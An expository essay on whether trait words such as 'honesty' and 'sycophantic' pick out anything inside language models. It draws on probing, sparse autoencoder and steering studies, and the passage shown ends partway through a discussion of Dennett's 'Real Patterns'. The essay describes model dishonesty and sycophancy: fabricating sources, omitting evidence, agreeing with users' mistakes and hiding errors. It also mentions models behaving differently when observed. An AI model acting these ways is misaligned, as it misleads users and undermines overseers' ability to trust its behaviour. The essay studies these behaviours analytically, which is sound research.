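# Do trait words such as "honesty" describe anything in a language model? Compression, prediction and causal tests

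## Trait words, internal features and what elimination would mean

A trait word, such as "honest", "sycophantic" or "power-seeking", is an everyday word for a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way. People use these words to describe one another, and now also to describe language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer may try to make a model honest, and a safety researcher may look for signs that it is power-seeking. Whether the words describe anything in these models is an open question.

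Much of the doubt about trait words comes from interpretability research, which studies how language models work internally. Researchers often find that the behaviour a single trait word describes depends on several separate internal features, and some conclude that the word should be dropped. Others reply that a coarse word can be worth keeping, whatever features are involved, if it is useful in a way that a list of those features is not.

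### What researchers measure inside a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes the steps. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It passes these vectors through many layers, and each layer updates them with information from the surrounding text. For example, the vector for "sat" can come to encode that "cat" stood before it. The model then computes its probabilities from the last vector. The numbers the network produces along the way are its activations. They are temporary and specific to one piece of text, whereas the weights are set during training and stay the same from one conversation to the next.

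A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers treat as one unit. It is often a direction in activation space, a very large space with one axis for each number in the activation vector. Each activation is a point in that space, and points further along the direction have more of the feature. Single neurons rarely make good units. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that a model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so each feature spreads over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many unrelated features. Researchers call this superposition.

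One way to look for a feature is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from activations alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a probe for truth. Its training data are a model's activations on sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", labelled "true", and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labelled "false". If the probe then classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth or about something that usually accompanies it. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" might fit nearly the same labels.

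A probe finds only what a researcher thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder works without such a question. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features taken from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model made by the company Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Write x for the model's activation vector. The autoencoder's reconstruction of it is

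x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is a number, zero or greater, for how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many texts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The next term penalises activity, with a weight λ that the researchers choose, which pushes most of the f's to zero. In the autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average. Since researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, any count of "the deception features" in a model depends on the dictionary used.

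Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A powerful probe could recover the moves from the activations and use the rules of the game to compute where every piece stands, even if the model itself did not track the board. To rule this out, researchers edit the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

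Steering is an edit of this kind that adds or removes a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. A common variant, clamping, overwrites a feature's activation with a chosen value. In the best-known demonstration, Templeton and colleagues steered Claude towards a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until, according to Grindrod, all its responses were about the bridge. Grindrod also calls the exercise somewhat artificial, because a noticeable effect usually requires an activation level that the feature would not reach by itself.

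### How a feature gets the label "deception"

The features in a learned dictionary come without names. Templeton and colleagues mostly started with prompts on a topic and looked at which features were active. The most strongly active features often tracked punctuation or particular words, so they used sets of prompts, kept the features that were active on all of them, and often discarded those that were also active on contrasting prompts. Sometimes they had a Claude model write the set, such as a collection of cases of "AIs pretending to be good".

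For each candidate, they then read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked for a common theme, with help from labels generated by another model. For a few features, they asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well the proposed description matched the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). They also used steering as a check, clamping a feature, often to five times its highest observed value, and comparing the output with what they would expect from the label.

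This procedure produced labels such as "influence / manipulation", "treacherous turns" and "biding time / hiding strength". The texts behind the last label include lines about people who wait years for revenge. The label is therefore primarily a summary of texts *about* concealment, most of them about human beings. It does not establish whether the same feature is active when the model itself conceals something. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things.

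A label can also be wrong in simpler ways, such as the one described in the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reports that the usual methods of selecting and checking features do not generally distinguish an abstract feature from one that tracks particular words. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to deceiving, or only to the word "lie" and related words.

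### What it means to call a model honest

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) reports the philosopher John Doris's account of what we assert when we call a person honest. The trait must be stable, meaning that the person shows it repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent, meaning that they also show it across very different kinds of situations, including those that make honest behaviour difficult.

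Consistency is the hardest of these requirements to meet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes a woman who is truthful with friends but usually lies to her parents and teachers, and remarks that we would hardly call her honest. Her behaviour is still stable, and anyone who knows her can predict that she will lie to her teachers. Doris would say that she has a "local" trait, tied to a narrow kind of situation, but not a "global" one, which is the kind everyday trait words refer to.

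Trait words are useful because they help people predict behavior in situations they haven't observed. Someone who has seen a colleague return extra change expects that colleague to own up to denting a parked car. Calling a model honest likewise predicts how it will respond to prompts nobody has tried yet. Researchers can check that prediction only on held-out situations, which are test cases not used to define or fit the description.

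A trait is therefore different from an active feature. A feature activating during a false answer is an event within that one answer, whereas the trait, if there is one, belongs to the model with its weights fixed and shows over many conversations. Features may help explain the trait, but nobody can identify it from a single activation.

### Honesty in four parts

In people, honesty covers a good deal. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* mentions keeping promises, telling the truth, not stealing and not cheating, and describes traits as coarse-grained because each covers such a wide range of behaviour. For a language model a narrower list will do. Suppose that a user asks a model for help with a report on a herbal supplement. The model might fall short of honesty in any of these ways:

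- Fabrication: it cites a clinical trial that never took place.
- Omission: it describes a small favourable trial and leaves out the large unfavourable one.
- Agreeing with a user's mistake: the user has misread a percentage, and the model confirms the misreading.
- Hiding its own errors: it notices that a table it produced earlier contains a wrong sum, and carries on without mentioning it.

The list draws on *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies the ways language models mislead. The paper treats fabrication and omission as mechanisms of deception, and agreement with incorrect reasoning as sycophancy. It has no heading for hiding one's own errors, though "undisclosed limitations" comes close. The four behaviors overlap somewhat, since a model can hide an error by saying nothing or by inventing an excuse, so anyone who counts them needs a rule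 for such cases. The paper defines deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs in those who receive it, which leaves open whether the model intends anything.

All four are behavioural parts of honesty, which an observer can count by reading what the model writes. Its internal parts, if it has any, are the features on which that behaviour depends. These need not match the behavioural parts, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. Shi and colleagues give three ways in which a model could produce the sentence "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety". The model may lack the facts and complete the text with something plausible. It may have access to mixed evidence and still side with the user's apparent belief, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have some objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that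 the false belief serves. Conversely, a single feature might contribute to all four kinds of dishonesty.

Cognitive scientists face the same difficulty with the brain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on the categories that theories of mind presuppose, repeats the remark that there is no "tennis forehand area" to discover. Tennis players still have forehands, so a skill can exist without having its own brain area. We therefore learn little from a report that honesty "has several parts" unless we know whether those parts are behavioural or internal.

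### Grouping different things as the same

Putting four kinds of conduct under one word is a case of coarse-graining, which means replacing many detailed states with fewer categories. *Coarse-Graining* (Flack, 2017) uses temperature as the example. The molecules in a room's air move at different speeds and change speed whenever they collide. A thermometer reading reflects only their average kinetic energy, so countless arrangements of the molecules would give the same reading. For most purposes, leaving out the individual molecules loses little. *Interlude 3*, a ComPADRE text for physics students, explains that the average settles at a highly stable value and changes according to definite quantitative laws, which seem to make no sense for a single molecule.

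Other groupings are less useful. Sorting rooms by whether they contain an odd or even number of air molecules also reduces countless states to two categories, but the category predicts nothing else about the room and changes whenever a single molecule leaves. Both groupings ignore detail, so ignoring detail doesn't count for or against the word "honest". Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers one test of a good grouping, which is whether the coarse description is more compact than a list of the details.

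### Kept, split, redrawn or eliminated

Researchers may keep a word as they learn more about what it refers to, even if their beliefs about the thing change greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of light. Physicists identified light with electromagnetic radiation and corrected many older ideas about it, but they never concluded that light didn't exist. "Honesty" would survive in the same way if the four parts turned out to form one tendency, however odd its internal workings.

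Splitting replaces one word with several narrower ones, each of which describes something. The philosopher Paul Griffiths has proposed splitting "emotion", which in his view covers automatic responses such as fear, more deliberate states such as jealousy, and social constructions. Piccinini and Scott, in *Splitting Concepts*, argue that what psychologists call concepts also divide into different kinds. In the case of honesty, fabricating and hiding errors might each be a lasting tendency, even if a model's record on one didn't help predict its record on the other.

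A word can also stay in use but cover different things, as "fish" did when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. Agreeing with a user's mistake might turn out to belong with flattery rather than honesty, while the other three parts stayed together. Dubova and Goldstone (2023), in *Carving joints into nature*, describe regrouping by causal mechanism as one method of revising scientific concepts. They also warn that existing concepts affect the evidence about them, because researchers tend to overstate how similar things with the same name are. Data collected under the heading "honesty" may therefore make the category look more coherent than it is.

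Elimination is the conclusion that a word refers to nothing, so serious description should drop it. The standard example is "demon". Modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome still describe the strange behaviour once blamed on demons, but they contain nothing that matches a malevolent spirit. If "honesty" were eliminated as a trait word, the invented trial and the concealed mistake would still have happened, and people could still call such answers dishonest. But we would conclude that no lasting tendency produces them, whether a broad one or a set of narrower ones that could replace it.

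Lesser changes are easily mistaken for elimination. Doctors stopped using the word "consumption" but still recognize the disease, which they now call tuberculosis. Botanists don't use the category of weeds, because it is subjective and cuts across the natural groups of plants, yet weeds exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests calling arguments like Griffiths's about emotion "category dissolution" or "conceptual fragmentation" rather than elimination. Showing that honesty in language models is a mix of different things would likewise show only that the word resembles "emotion" or perhaps "weed". Eliminating honesty would require showing that, like demons, it doesn't exist.

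### What a trait word has to do

If we already know how often a model fabricates, omits information, agrees with mistakes and hides errors, calling it dishonest has to add something to those four rates. The word might convey nearly the same information in less space. It might predict the model's behavior in held-out situations better than the four separate rates do. Or it might refer to something developers can change, with the same effect on all four behaviors in both old and new settings.

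Failure is harder to identify. The four figures might hardly correlate, a probe for dishonesty might fail on a new set of prompts, or an autoencoder might yield ten features where a researcher hoped for one. Any of these results could mean that the word picks out nothing, but it could also mean that the measurement was poor, that the situations were badly chosen, or that the word needs splitting into narrower terms. Showing that the word picks out nothing requires a result that a defender of the word could not explain in one of these other ways.

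## The argument for dropping trait words, and the premises it needs

"Sycophantic", the word for a model that agrees with its user or flatters them too much, makes a good test case for the argument against trait words, because two recent studies take sycophancy apart in detail. The argument for dropping the word goes like this:

1. People who call a model sycophantic assume that one thing inside it produces the behaviour.
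2. Inside the model, several separable things produce it.
3. So the word "sycophantic" refers to nothing in the model.
4. So researchers should drop the word and describe the model by its features.

The argument needs two more premises. If the first two statements are true, people who use the word are wrong about what causes sycophancy. That doesn't show that the word refers to nothing, since people were once wrong about light too, and light exists. That conclusion also requires that a word covering several internal things refers to none of them. The recommendation to use features instead requires that features describe a model better than trait words do.

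### From beliefs to "emotion" and "concept"

An earlier version of the argument was about human beliefs. We normally treat beliefs as separate items. Someone goes to the kitchen because she believes there is milk in the fridge, and her belief that Paris is in France plays no part in her going. In 1990 the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described a small connectionist network they had trained to judge whether sentences such as "dogs have fur" were true. Connectionist networks are artificial neural networks, and some psychologists proposed them as models of human memory. The network stored everything it had learned in one set of weights, and no part of it held only the information about dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the three philosophers concluded that if models of this kind turned out to be right about people, then people would have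 no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Some critics replied that a more sophisticated analysis could pick out the stored information that caused a particular answer. Others, including Dennett, replied that talking about beliefs never committed anyone to separate items in the head. Both replies apply to language models. Probes and steering are analyses of the kind the first group had in mind, and a defender of "sycophantic" can say that the word describes a model's behavior, whatever mechanism produces it.

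The argument against trait words starts from a model with too many separable parts, whereas the 1990 argument started from a network with too few. Its closest precedents are later proposals about the words "emotion" and "concept". Griffiths wanted to split "emotion" because he thought that the states it covers almost certainly depend on very different mechanisms. Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, makes a similar case about "concept" in psychology. He defines a concept of dogs as the information about dogs that people retrieve from long-term memory by default when they classify or reason. He thinks this information comes in several kinds, including a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), a set of exemplars (memories of particular dogs) and a theory that explains why dogs are the way they are. He concludes that psychologists should probably abandon the notion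 of a concept and study these kinds instead.

Some of Machery's critics doubt that the kinds are as separate as he needs. Virtel, in *A Response to Machery’s Response*, recalls arguing jointly with Gualtiero Piccinini that Machery had too little evidence that people use prototypes and exemplars in distinct cognitive processes. The same doubt can arise about features, since two directions in a model's activations may be easy to tell apart and still contribute to one process.

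### Taking sycophancy apart

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) compares three behaviours. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim. In genuine agreement, it repeats a user's true claim. In sycophantic praise, it flatters the user, whether or not the claim is true. If a user says 18 − 12 is 5, a model that calls the user brilliant and gives 5 as the answer shows both kinds of sycophancy. To rule out ignorance, the researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally.

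Their material consisted of arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They varied two things independently: whether the user's claim was true, and whether the response contained praise. For each behaviour they then computed a direction w from the model's activations h:

w = (average h when the behaviour is present) − (average h when it is absent)

To test a direction, they measured how far each new activation lay along it and calculated an AUROC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

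In the main model, Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in the early layers, with a similarity of about 0.99, but the similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Between layers 20 and 30, the directions separated the two kinds of agreement almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.97. The early layers therefore seem to carry a general signal of agreement, while the distinction between agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones appears later. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both kinds of agreement in every layer. The geometry was similar in four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B.

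Different directions can have the same effect, so Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered the models. They added a multiple of w to the activations at one layer at a time and counted how often each behaviour occurred. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers. The largest change in either of the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point. The corresponding figures were 9.3 and 0.4 points for praise, and 8.7 and 0.4 for genuine agreement. The effects were less separate in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering towards praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

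They also found that after deleting the directions for one behaviour from the activations, they could no longer detect that behaviour but could still detect the other two in the later layers. Steering a behaviour still worked after they had deleted the directions for the others.

The results were weaker on harder material. One test used questions that attract popular misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver Airport. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as it changed any other. In a test with multi-turn conversations, steering towards sycophantic agreement made the model stop challenging a false assumption 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns when steering towards genuine agreement. But the two directions increased the number of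 times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither test was designed to measure praise.

The distance between praise and sycophantic agreement favours splitting the word "sycophantic", but sycophantic agreement is also distant from genuine agreement, which favours keeping at least part of the word. The two kinds of agreement can look the same in the model's output, since in both the model repeats what the user said. But its activations distinguish roughly the cases that the word distinguishes, so "sycophantic" is more than our name for the occasions when a general tendency to agree happens to produce a mistake.

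The study's design also limits what it can show. The researchers varied praise and agreement independently, so the two were uncorrelated in their material from the start. This is the right way to test whether someone can change one without changing the other, but it doesn't show whether the two go together in ordinary use, where a model that flatters people a lot may also tend to accept their mistakes.

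Other researchers had already steered "sycophancy" as a whole, apparently successfully. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so adding it changes several at once. They call sycophancy a family of behaviours rather than concluding that it is unreal, and they recommend testing each behaviour separately, because a model that accepts fewer false claims may flatter its users as much as before.

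### Splitting agreement again

Sycophantic agreement may not be a basic unit. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) divide it into two kinds in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim, then accepts the claim when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, it takes a neutral position on a matter of opinion, then adopts the user's view.

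The researchers generated 3,000 conversations of each kind with GPT-5-mini. In each one, the user pushed back with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 judged whether it was sycophantic. A person checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 88. Each final dataset contained 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations.

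The main test was transfer. If the two kinds of sycophancy share a representation, a probe trained on one kind should detect the other, and a steering direction taken from one kind should change the other. The two models gave different results:

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the factual probe on factual cases | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on opinion cases | 0.91 | 0.61 |
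| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinion cases | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on factual cases | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, steering with the factual direction | 68 points | 22 points |
| Change in factual sycophancy, steering with the opinion direction | 64 points | 11 points |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, steering with the opinion direction | 80 points | 59 points |
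| Change in opinion sycophancy, steering with the factual direction | 82 points | 19 points |
| Cosine similarity of the two steering directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |

In Gemma, either direction works about equally well for both kinds of sycophancy, but in Llama each direction works much better for its own kind. When Baez and colleagues steered Llama with one combined direction, they could reduce opinion sycophancy to 14% before the quality of the replies suffered too much. With two separate directions, they reached 7%. The gain for factual sycophancy was smaller, from 11% with the combined direction to 9% with separate ones.

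A simple classifier that used only the words of the replies scored 0.97 and 0.91 on Gemma's two datasets, nearly as high as the probes trained on activations. Gemma may use similar phrases whenever it gives in, and the probes may partly detect those phrases. The steering results are therefore better evidence of a shared cause.

A probe's ability to tell two things apart is also weak evidence that the model has a separate internal part for each. A probe could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy perfectly in both models, including Gemma, where one direction controls both. It could also distinguish factual from opinion conversations almost perfectly when the model was *not* sycophantic, because facts and opinions are different subjects and activations reflect the subject of a conversation. If every distinction a probe can detect counted as a separate part, the number of parts would grow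 with the number of ways to sort the examples.

### Does variety inside make a word empty?

Gemma and Llama both drop a correct answer when a user objects. If a word that covers several internal things referred to none of them, "sycophantic agreement" would refer to something in Gemma and to nothing in Llama. It would be more natural to say that both models are sycophantic and that the behaviour has a different internal basis in each.

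It's also doubtful that people who use the word assume a single cause. Vennemeyer and colleagues note that some researchers treat sycophancy as one mechanism, while others study opinion agreement and flattery as separate behaviours. On Doris's account, a trait requires similar conduct across different situations, whatever causes it. Dennett's reply about beliefs applies here too, since an argument against a word should not depend on assumptions that its users don't need to make.

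Many scientific terms have several meanings or referents. *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism* (Taylor and Vickers, 2016) lists twenty that philosophers or scientists have treated this way, including "species", "acid", "memory" and "health". Some biologists define a species as a group of organisms that interbreed, and others as a group with a common ancestry. Neither definition is correct for every purpose, because the interbreeding definition is useless for organisms that reproduce asexually, but biologists need it to understand the evolution of many other species.

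Taylor and Vickers think that researchers should eliminate such terms more often, and offer two rules of thumb. The case for elimination is stronger the more theoretical roles a term has, because people are then more likely to use it in different senses without noticing. It is also stronger the more an argument depends on the term. They think both rules apply to a dispute about whether classical electrodynamics is consistent. Philosophers reached opposite answers because they meant slightly different things by the theory's name. Taylor and Vickers also discuss "hard" in materials science, which can mean difficult to scratch, dent or break, among other things. An engineer comparing two materials should say which of these she means, but people can still call diamonds hard in ordinary conversation.

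The same advice applies to "sycophantic". If a paper measures only agreement with false claims but says a new method "reduces sycophancy", its conclusion depends on what the word means, and readers may think the method also reduces flattery. The paper should name the behaviour it measured. The exact sense matters much less in a general warning to users that a chatbot is sycophantic. Taylor and Vickers call this approach selective eliminativism, because the same term can be harmful in one discussion and harmless in another.

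Their proposal is about which words to use, and they explicitly set aside whether the things those words name exist. They also think that dropping a term unnecessarily does little harm, because people can say the same things in other words. This is less clear for trait words, because dropping "sycophantic" loses information if the word helps people predict conduct that they couldn't predict from a list of narrower terms.

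Ramsey (2021), in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to calling proposals like Griffiths's and Machery's eliminativism. They only dissolve a category, whose members remain, whereas the 1990 argument about networks, which Ramsey co-wrote, aimed to show that something might not exist. Ramsey finds it ironic that philosophers who warn against putting different things under one label have put two different views under "eliminativism". *Method Before Ontology*, a later defence of the wider use, replies that these proposals do more than dissolve categories. The dispute is partly about a name, but the distinction matters here because the sycophancy studies give reasons to divide a category, and each of the resulting categories has plenty of members.

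Pino Rojas (2016), in *A Defence of the Theoretical Relevance of the Term ‘Concept’*, uses the name "Heterogeneity-Eliminativism Fallacy" for the inference that a term should be dropped because the things it covers vary. He gives several reasons why this inference fails, and each has a counterpart for trait words.

One reason is that a useful category can contain narrower ones. "Sycophancy" could include praise and agreement, as "memory" includes short-term and long-term memory. Some categories are also useful because they are abstract. Pino Rojas mentions predators as an example. A spider and a shark catch their food in different ways, but an ecologist can still make general statements about how predators affect the animals they eat. Likewise, several mechanisms could lead a model to side with the user, and a general statement about when it does so could still be true.

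Another reason is that the list of candidates may be incomplete. Machery considered prototypes, exemplars and theories, and Pino Rojas replies that concepts might be something else. In the sycophancy studies, the candidates are directions in a model's activations. Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviours might share structure that their linear methods cannot detect. They regard their results as enough to reject a single, fully unified mechanism, which is a weaker claim than saying the behaviours have nothing in common.

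Even Machery doesn't rely on variety alone. As Taylor and Vickers point out, he accepts that a useful term can deserve to stay even if it doesn't pick out a natural kind, a grouping that exists independently of our interests. He also argues that "concept" causes confusion and gets in the way of better classifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if mixed membership were enough to eliminate a term, psychologists would have to give up "memory" and "inference" too. The premise can be repaired only by adding that the grouping isn't useful, which counting features cannot establish.

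### Are features the better level?

The argument's last step replaces trait words with features. This would be a clear improvement if features were the basic parts of a model, as atoms are of a molecule. But the features researchers find depend heavily on the methods they use to look for them.

Sparse autoencoders show this most clearly. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Researchers call this feature splitting. If a word that matched several features referred to nothing, then whether "San Francisco" referred to anything in Claude 3 Sonnet would depend on the size of the autoencoder used to study it.

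Larger dictionaries can also merge things that a smaller dictionary represents separately, because training penalises activity by λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …). Suppose that a model represents "red" and "square" as two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. With one feature for each, both at activity 1, the penalty for a red square is 2λ. A single feature for "red square", pointing along the sum of the two directions, has length √2 and reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favours a dedicated feature for a common combination, even when the model represents colour and shape separately.

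*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tested whether autoencoders converge on one complete list of basic features. Leask and colleagues moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some replaced features already there, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. Many features in large dictionaries broke down into simpler ones, so they weren't basic. A feature for Einstein, for example, became a combination of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for another method of finding basic features or choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

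The features found depend on the random numbers from which training starts, as well as on dictionary size. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers between runs. In one case, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Two research teams could therefore follow the same procedure on the same model and get largely different lists of its parts.

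If many dictionaries are possible, researchers need some way to choose between them. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length. Imagine sending someone a model's activations in code, to some agreed accuracy. For each active feature, the message has to identify the feature and state how active it is. In a simple code, the length for one activation is roughly

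k × (log₂N + b) bits

where k is the number of active features, N is the size of the dictionary and b is the number of bits used to state each feature's activity. Identifying one feature among a million takes about 20 bits, and one among 34 million takes about 25. If b is 8, each active feature costs 28 bits with the smaller dictionary and 33 with the larger. For the same accuracy, the larger dictionary gives a shorter message only if it reduces the number of active features by more than about 15%. Splitting a feature now has a price, which the usual penalty on activity ignores.

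Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. A dictionary of tiny fragments needs many features to describe each image, while a dictionary of whole digits must contain an enormous number of features to choose from. The shortest descriptions used features of intermediate size, which represented substantial line segments. By the same measure, a trait word might in principle give a shorter description than the finer features beneath it.

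Their paper also suggested dictionaries organised in levels, and other researchers have since built some. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) train several dictionaries at once, each nested inside the next. The smallest has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so it tends to keep general features, while the larger ones add detail. The method reduces some of the problems with splitting but is slightly less accurate. A researcher can use a general feature for one purpose and a specific one for another, much as people do with "dishonest" and "fabricates sources", and the method doesn't identify any one level as the real one.

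The directions in the sycophancy studies come from a different method, but they also depend on the researchers' choices. Each is a difference between averages over labelled examples, so different labels give a different direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues had one direction for sycophantic agreement, but Baez and colleagues sorted their examples more finely and found two in Llama. Sorting factual sycophancy by subject, or by how firmly the user objects, might yield more.

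Sycophancy can also be divided in entirely different ways. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that it is a mixture of personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness, so its parts are themselves named by trait words. In small Llama and Qwen models, they compared a direction for sycophancy with directions for six traits from human personality research. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and had little or no relation to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. These early results rest on cosine similarity alone, without steering, but they are a reminder that there is no single answer yet to what sycophancy consists of.

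Features can still be real, since adding a direction can change a model's behaviour by 60 points. But like trait words, they leave out detail and group different activations together. Anyone who rejects trait words because they are coarse, or because they can be divided further, has the same reason to reject features.

### Can internal methods do without behaviour?

Friedman and Duede go further and argue that internal methods are too fragile for answering questions about a model's mind unless researchers also study how the model behaves in many different settings. They criticize a common procedure in which researchers look for an internal state, check it against a list of things that a belief or an intention should do, and claim to have found one.

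One of their worries is that results depend on the categories researchers choose. In research on Othello, investigators probed a model's activations for the state of the board. The results differed greatly depending on whether they labeled the squares as black and white or as "mine" and "yours". A probe may therefore fail only because the researcher described the right information in the wrong terms. A probe for sycophancy could fail for the same reason.

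Very different states can also pass the same test. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance guides what she says in court, as a belief would, and a probe might not distinguish the two. The difference appears when circumstances change, because a belief should follow the evidence from one setting to another, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers need to vary the setting to tell the two apart.

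They model their approach on neuroscience. Some fish find their way in the dark by producing a weak electric field, and when two of them meet, they adjust their signals to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish hunt that whole-body signals correspond to communication with other fish, while prey produces a signal over a small area. Observing this behaviour led them to apply small-area signals, and they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

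For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the prompts, the training, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They also want severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. In one study they describe, researchers asked models for their views on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, then observed whether the models chose single-use or reusable utensils. Without examining activations, the researchers found that both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had read or debated about the subject.

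The sycophancy studies support part of this case. Vennemeyer and colleagues had to decide which responses counted as praise before they could compute a direction for it, and they needed a separate classifier to find out whether steering had produced more praise. A feature with no known connection to behaviour would just be a pattern of numbers, so researchers will still need descriptions of behaviour once they have the features.

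But a defender of features can fairly reply that behaviour can mislead too. Friedman and Duede themselves allow that a model may act differently when it detects an observer, and that its reports about its own reasoning are often wrong. A model that flatters nobody during a test may flatter people afterwards, and more tests of the same kind might not reveal this, but internal evidence could. Goldstein and Levinstein argue more generally that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but complete access to what happens inside the models.

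Internal evidence can also separate cases that look alike from outside. When a model agrees with a user on a question to which nobody knows the answer, its reply doesn't show whether the agreement is sycophantic. A direction that separates sycophantic from other agreement on questions with known answers might help, if it still works on questions without them. Features can also offer better control. Baez and colleagues steered Llama with two directions instead of one and halved the lowest rate of opinion sycophancy they could reach.

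These are good reasons to study features, and for some tasks to prefer them to trait words. A developer who wants to reduce a model's flattery without reducing its agreement needs to know that the two have separate directions. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's advice needs to know how it will respond to new questions. A list of features helps with that only if someone has also found out how those features affect the model's answers to such questions, and a trait word has to meet the same standard.

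## Compression: when a pattern counts as real

Dennett (1991) developed a standard of this kind in *Real Patterns* to defend beliefs. Many philosophers assumed that beliefs either exist in the brain as definite items or don't exist at all, and he wanted a position in between. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody will find by taking an object apart, but it is useful for describing the forces on the object. To explain when such an abstraction should be called real, he begins with pictures made of dots.

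### Nine hundred dots

Each picture, which Dennett calls a frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on along every row, which produces a pattern of five black squares that Dennett calls "bar code". He made six frames with this program and added varying amounts of random noise. In one frame the squares are nearly perfect. In two others the noise is 25%, and the squares are still visible. The last frame looks like pure noise.

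Suppose someone has to send a frame to a person who can't see it. They could send the colour of every dot in turn, which takes one bit per dot, or 900 bits. This list, called the bit map, works for any picture. They could instead send the rule for bar code, followed by a list of the dots that break it. If that message is shorter than 900 bits, the sender has made use of some order in the picture. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had defined a random series as one with no description much shorter than the series itself. Building on this definition, Dennett says that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

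The saving depends on the number of exceptions. If a fraction p of the dots breaks the rule, and these dots are scattered at random, an efficient code needs about H(p) bits per dot to identify them, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

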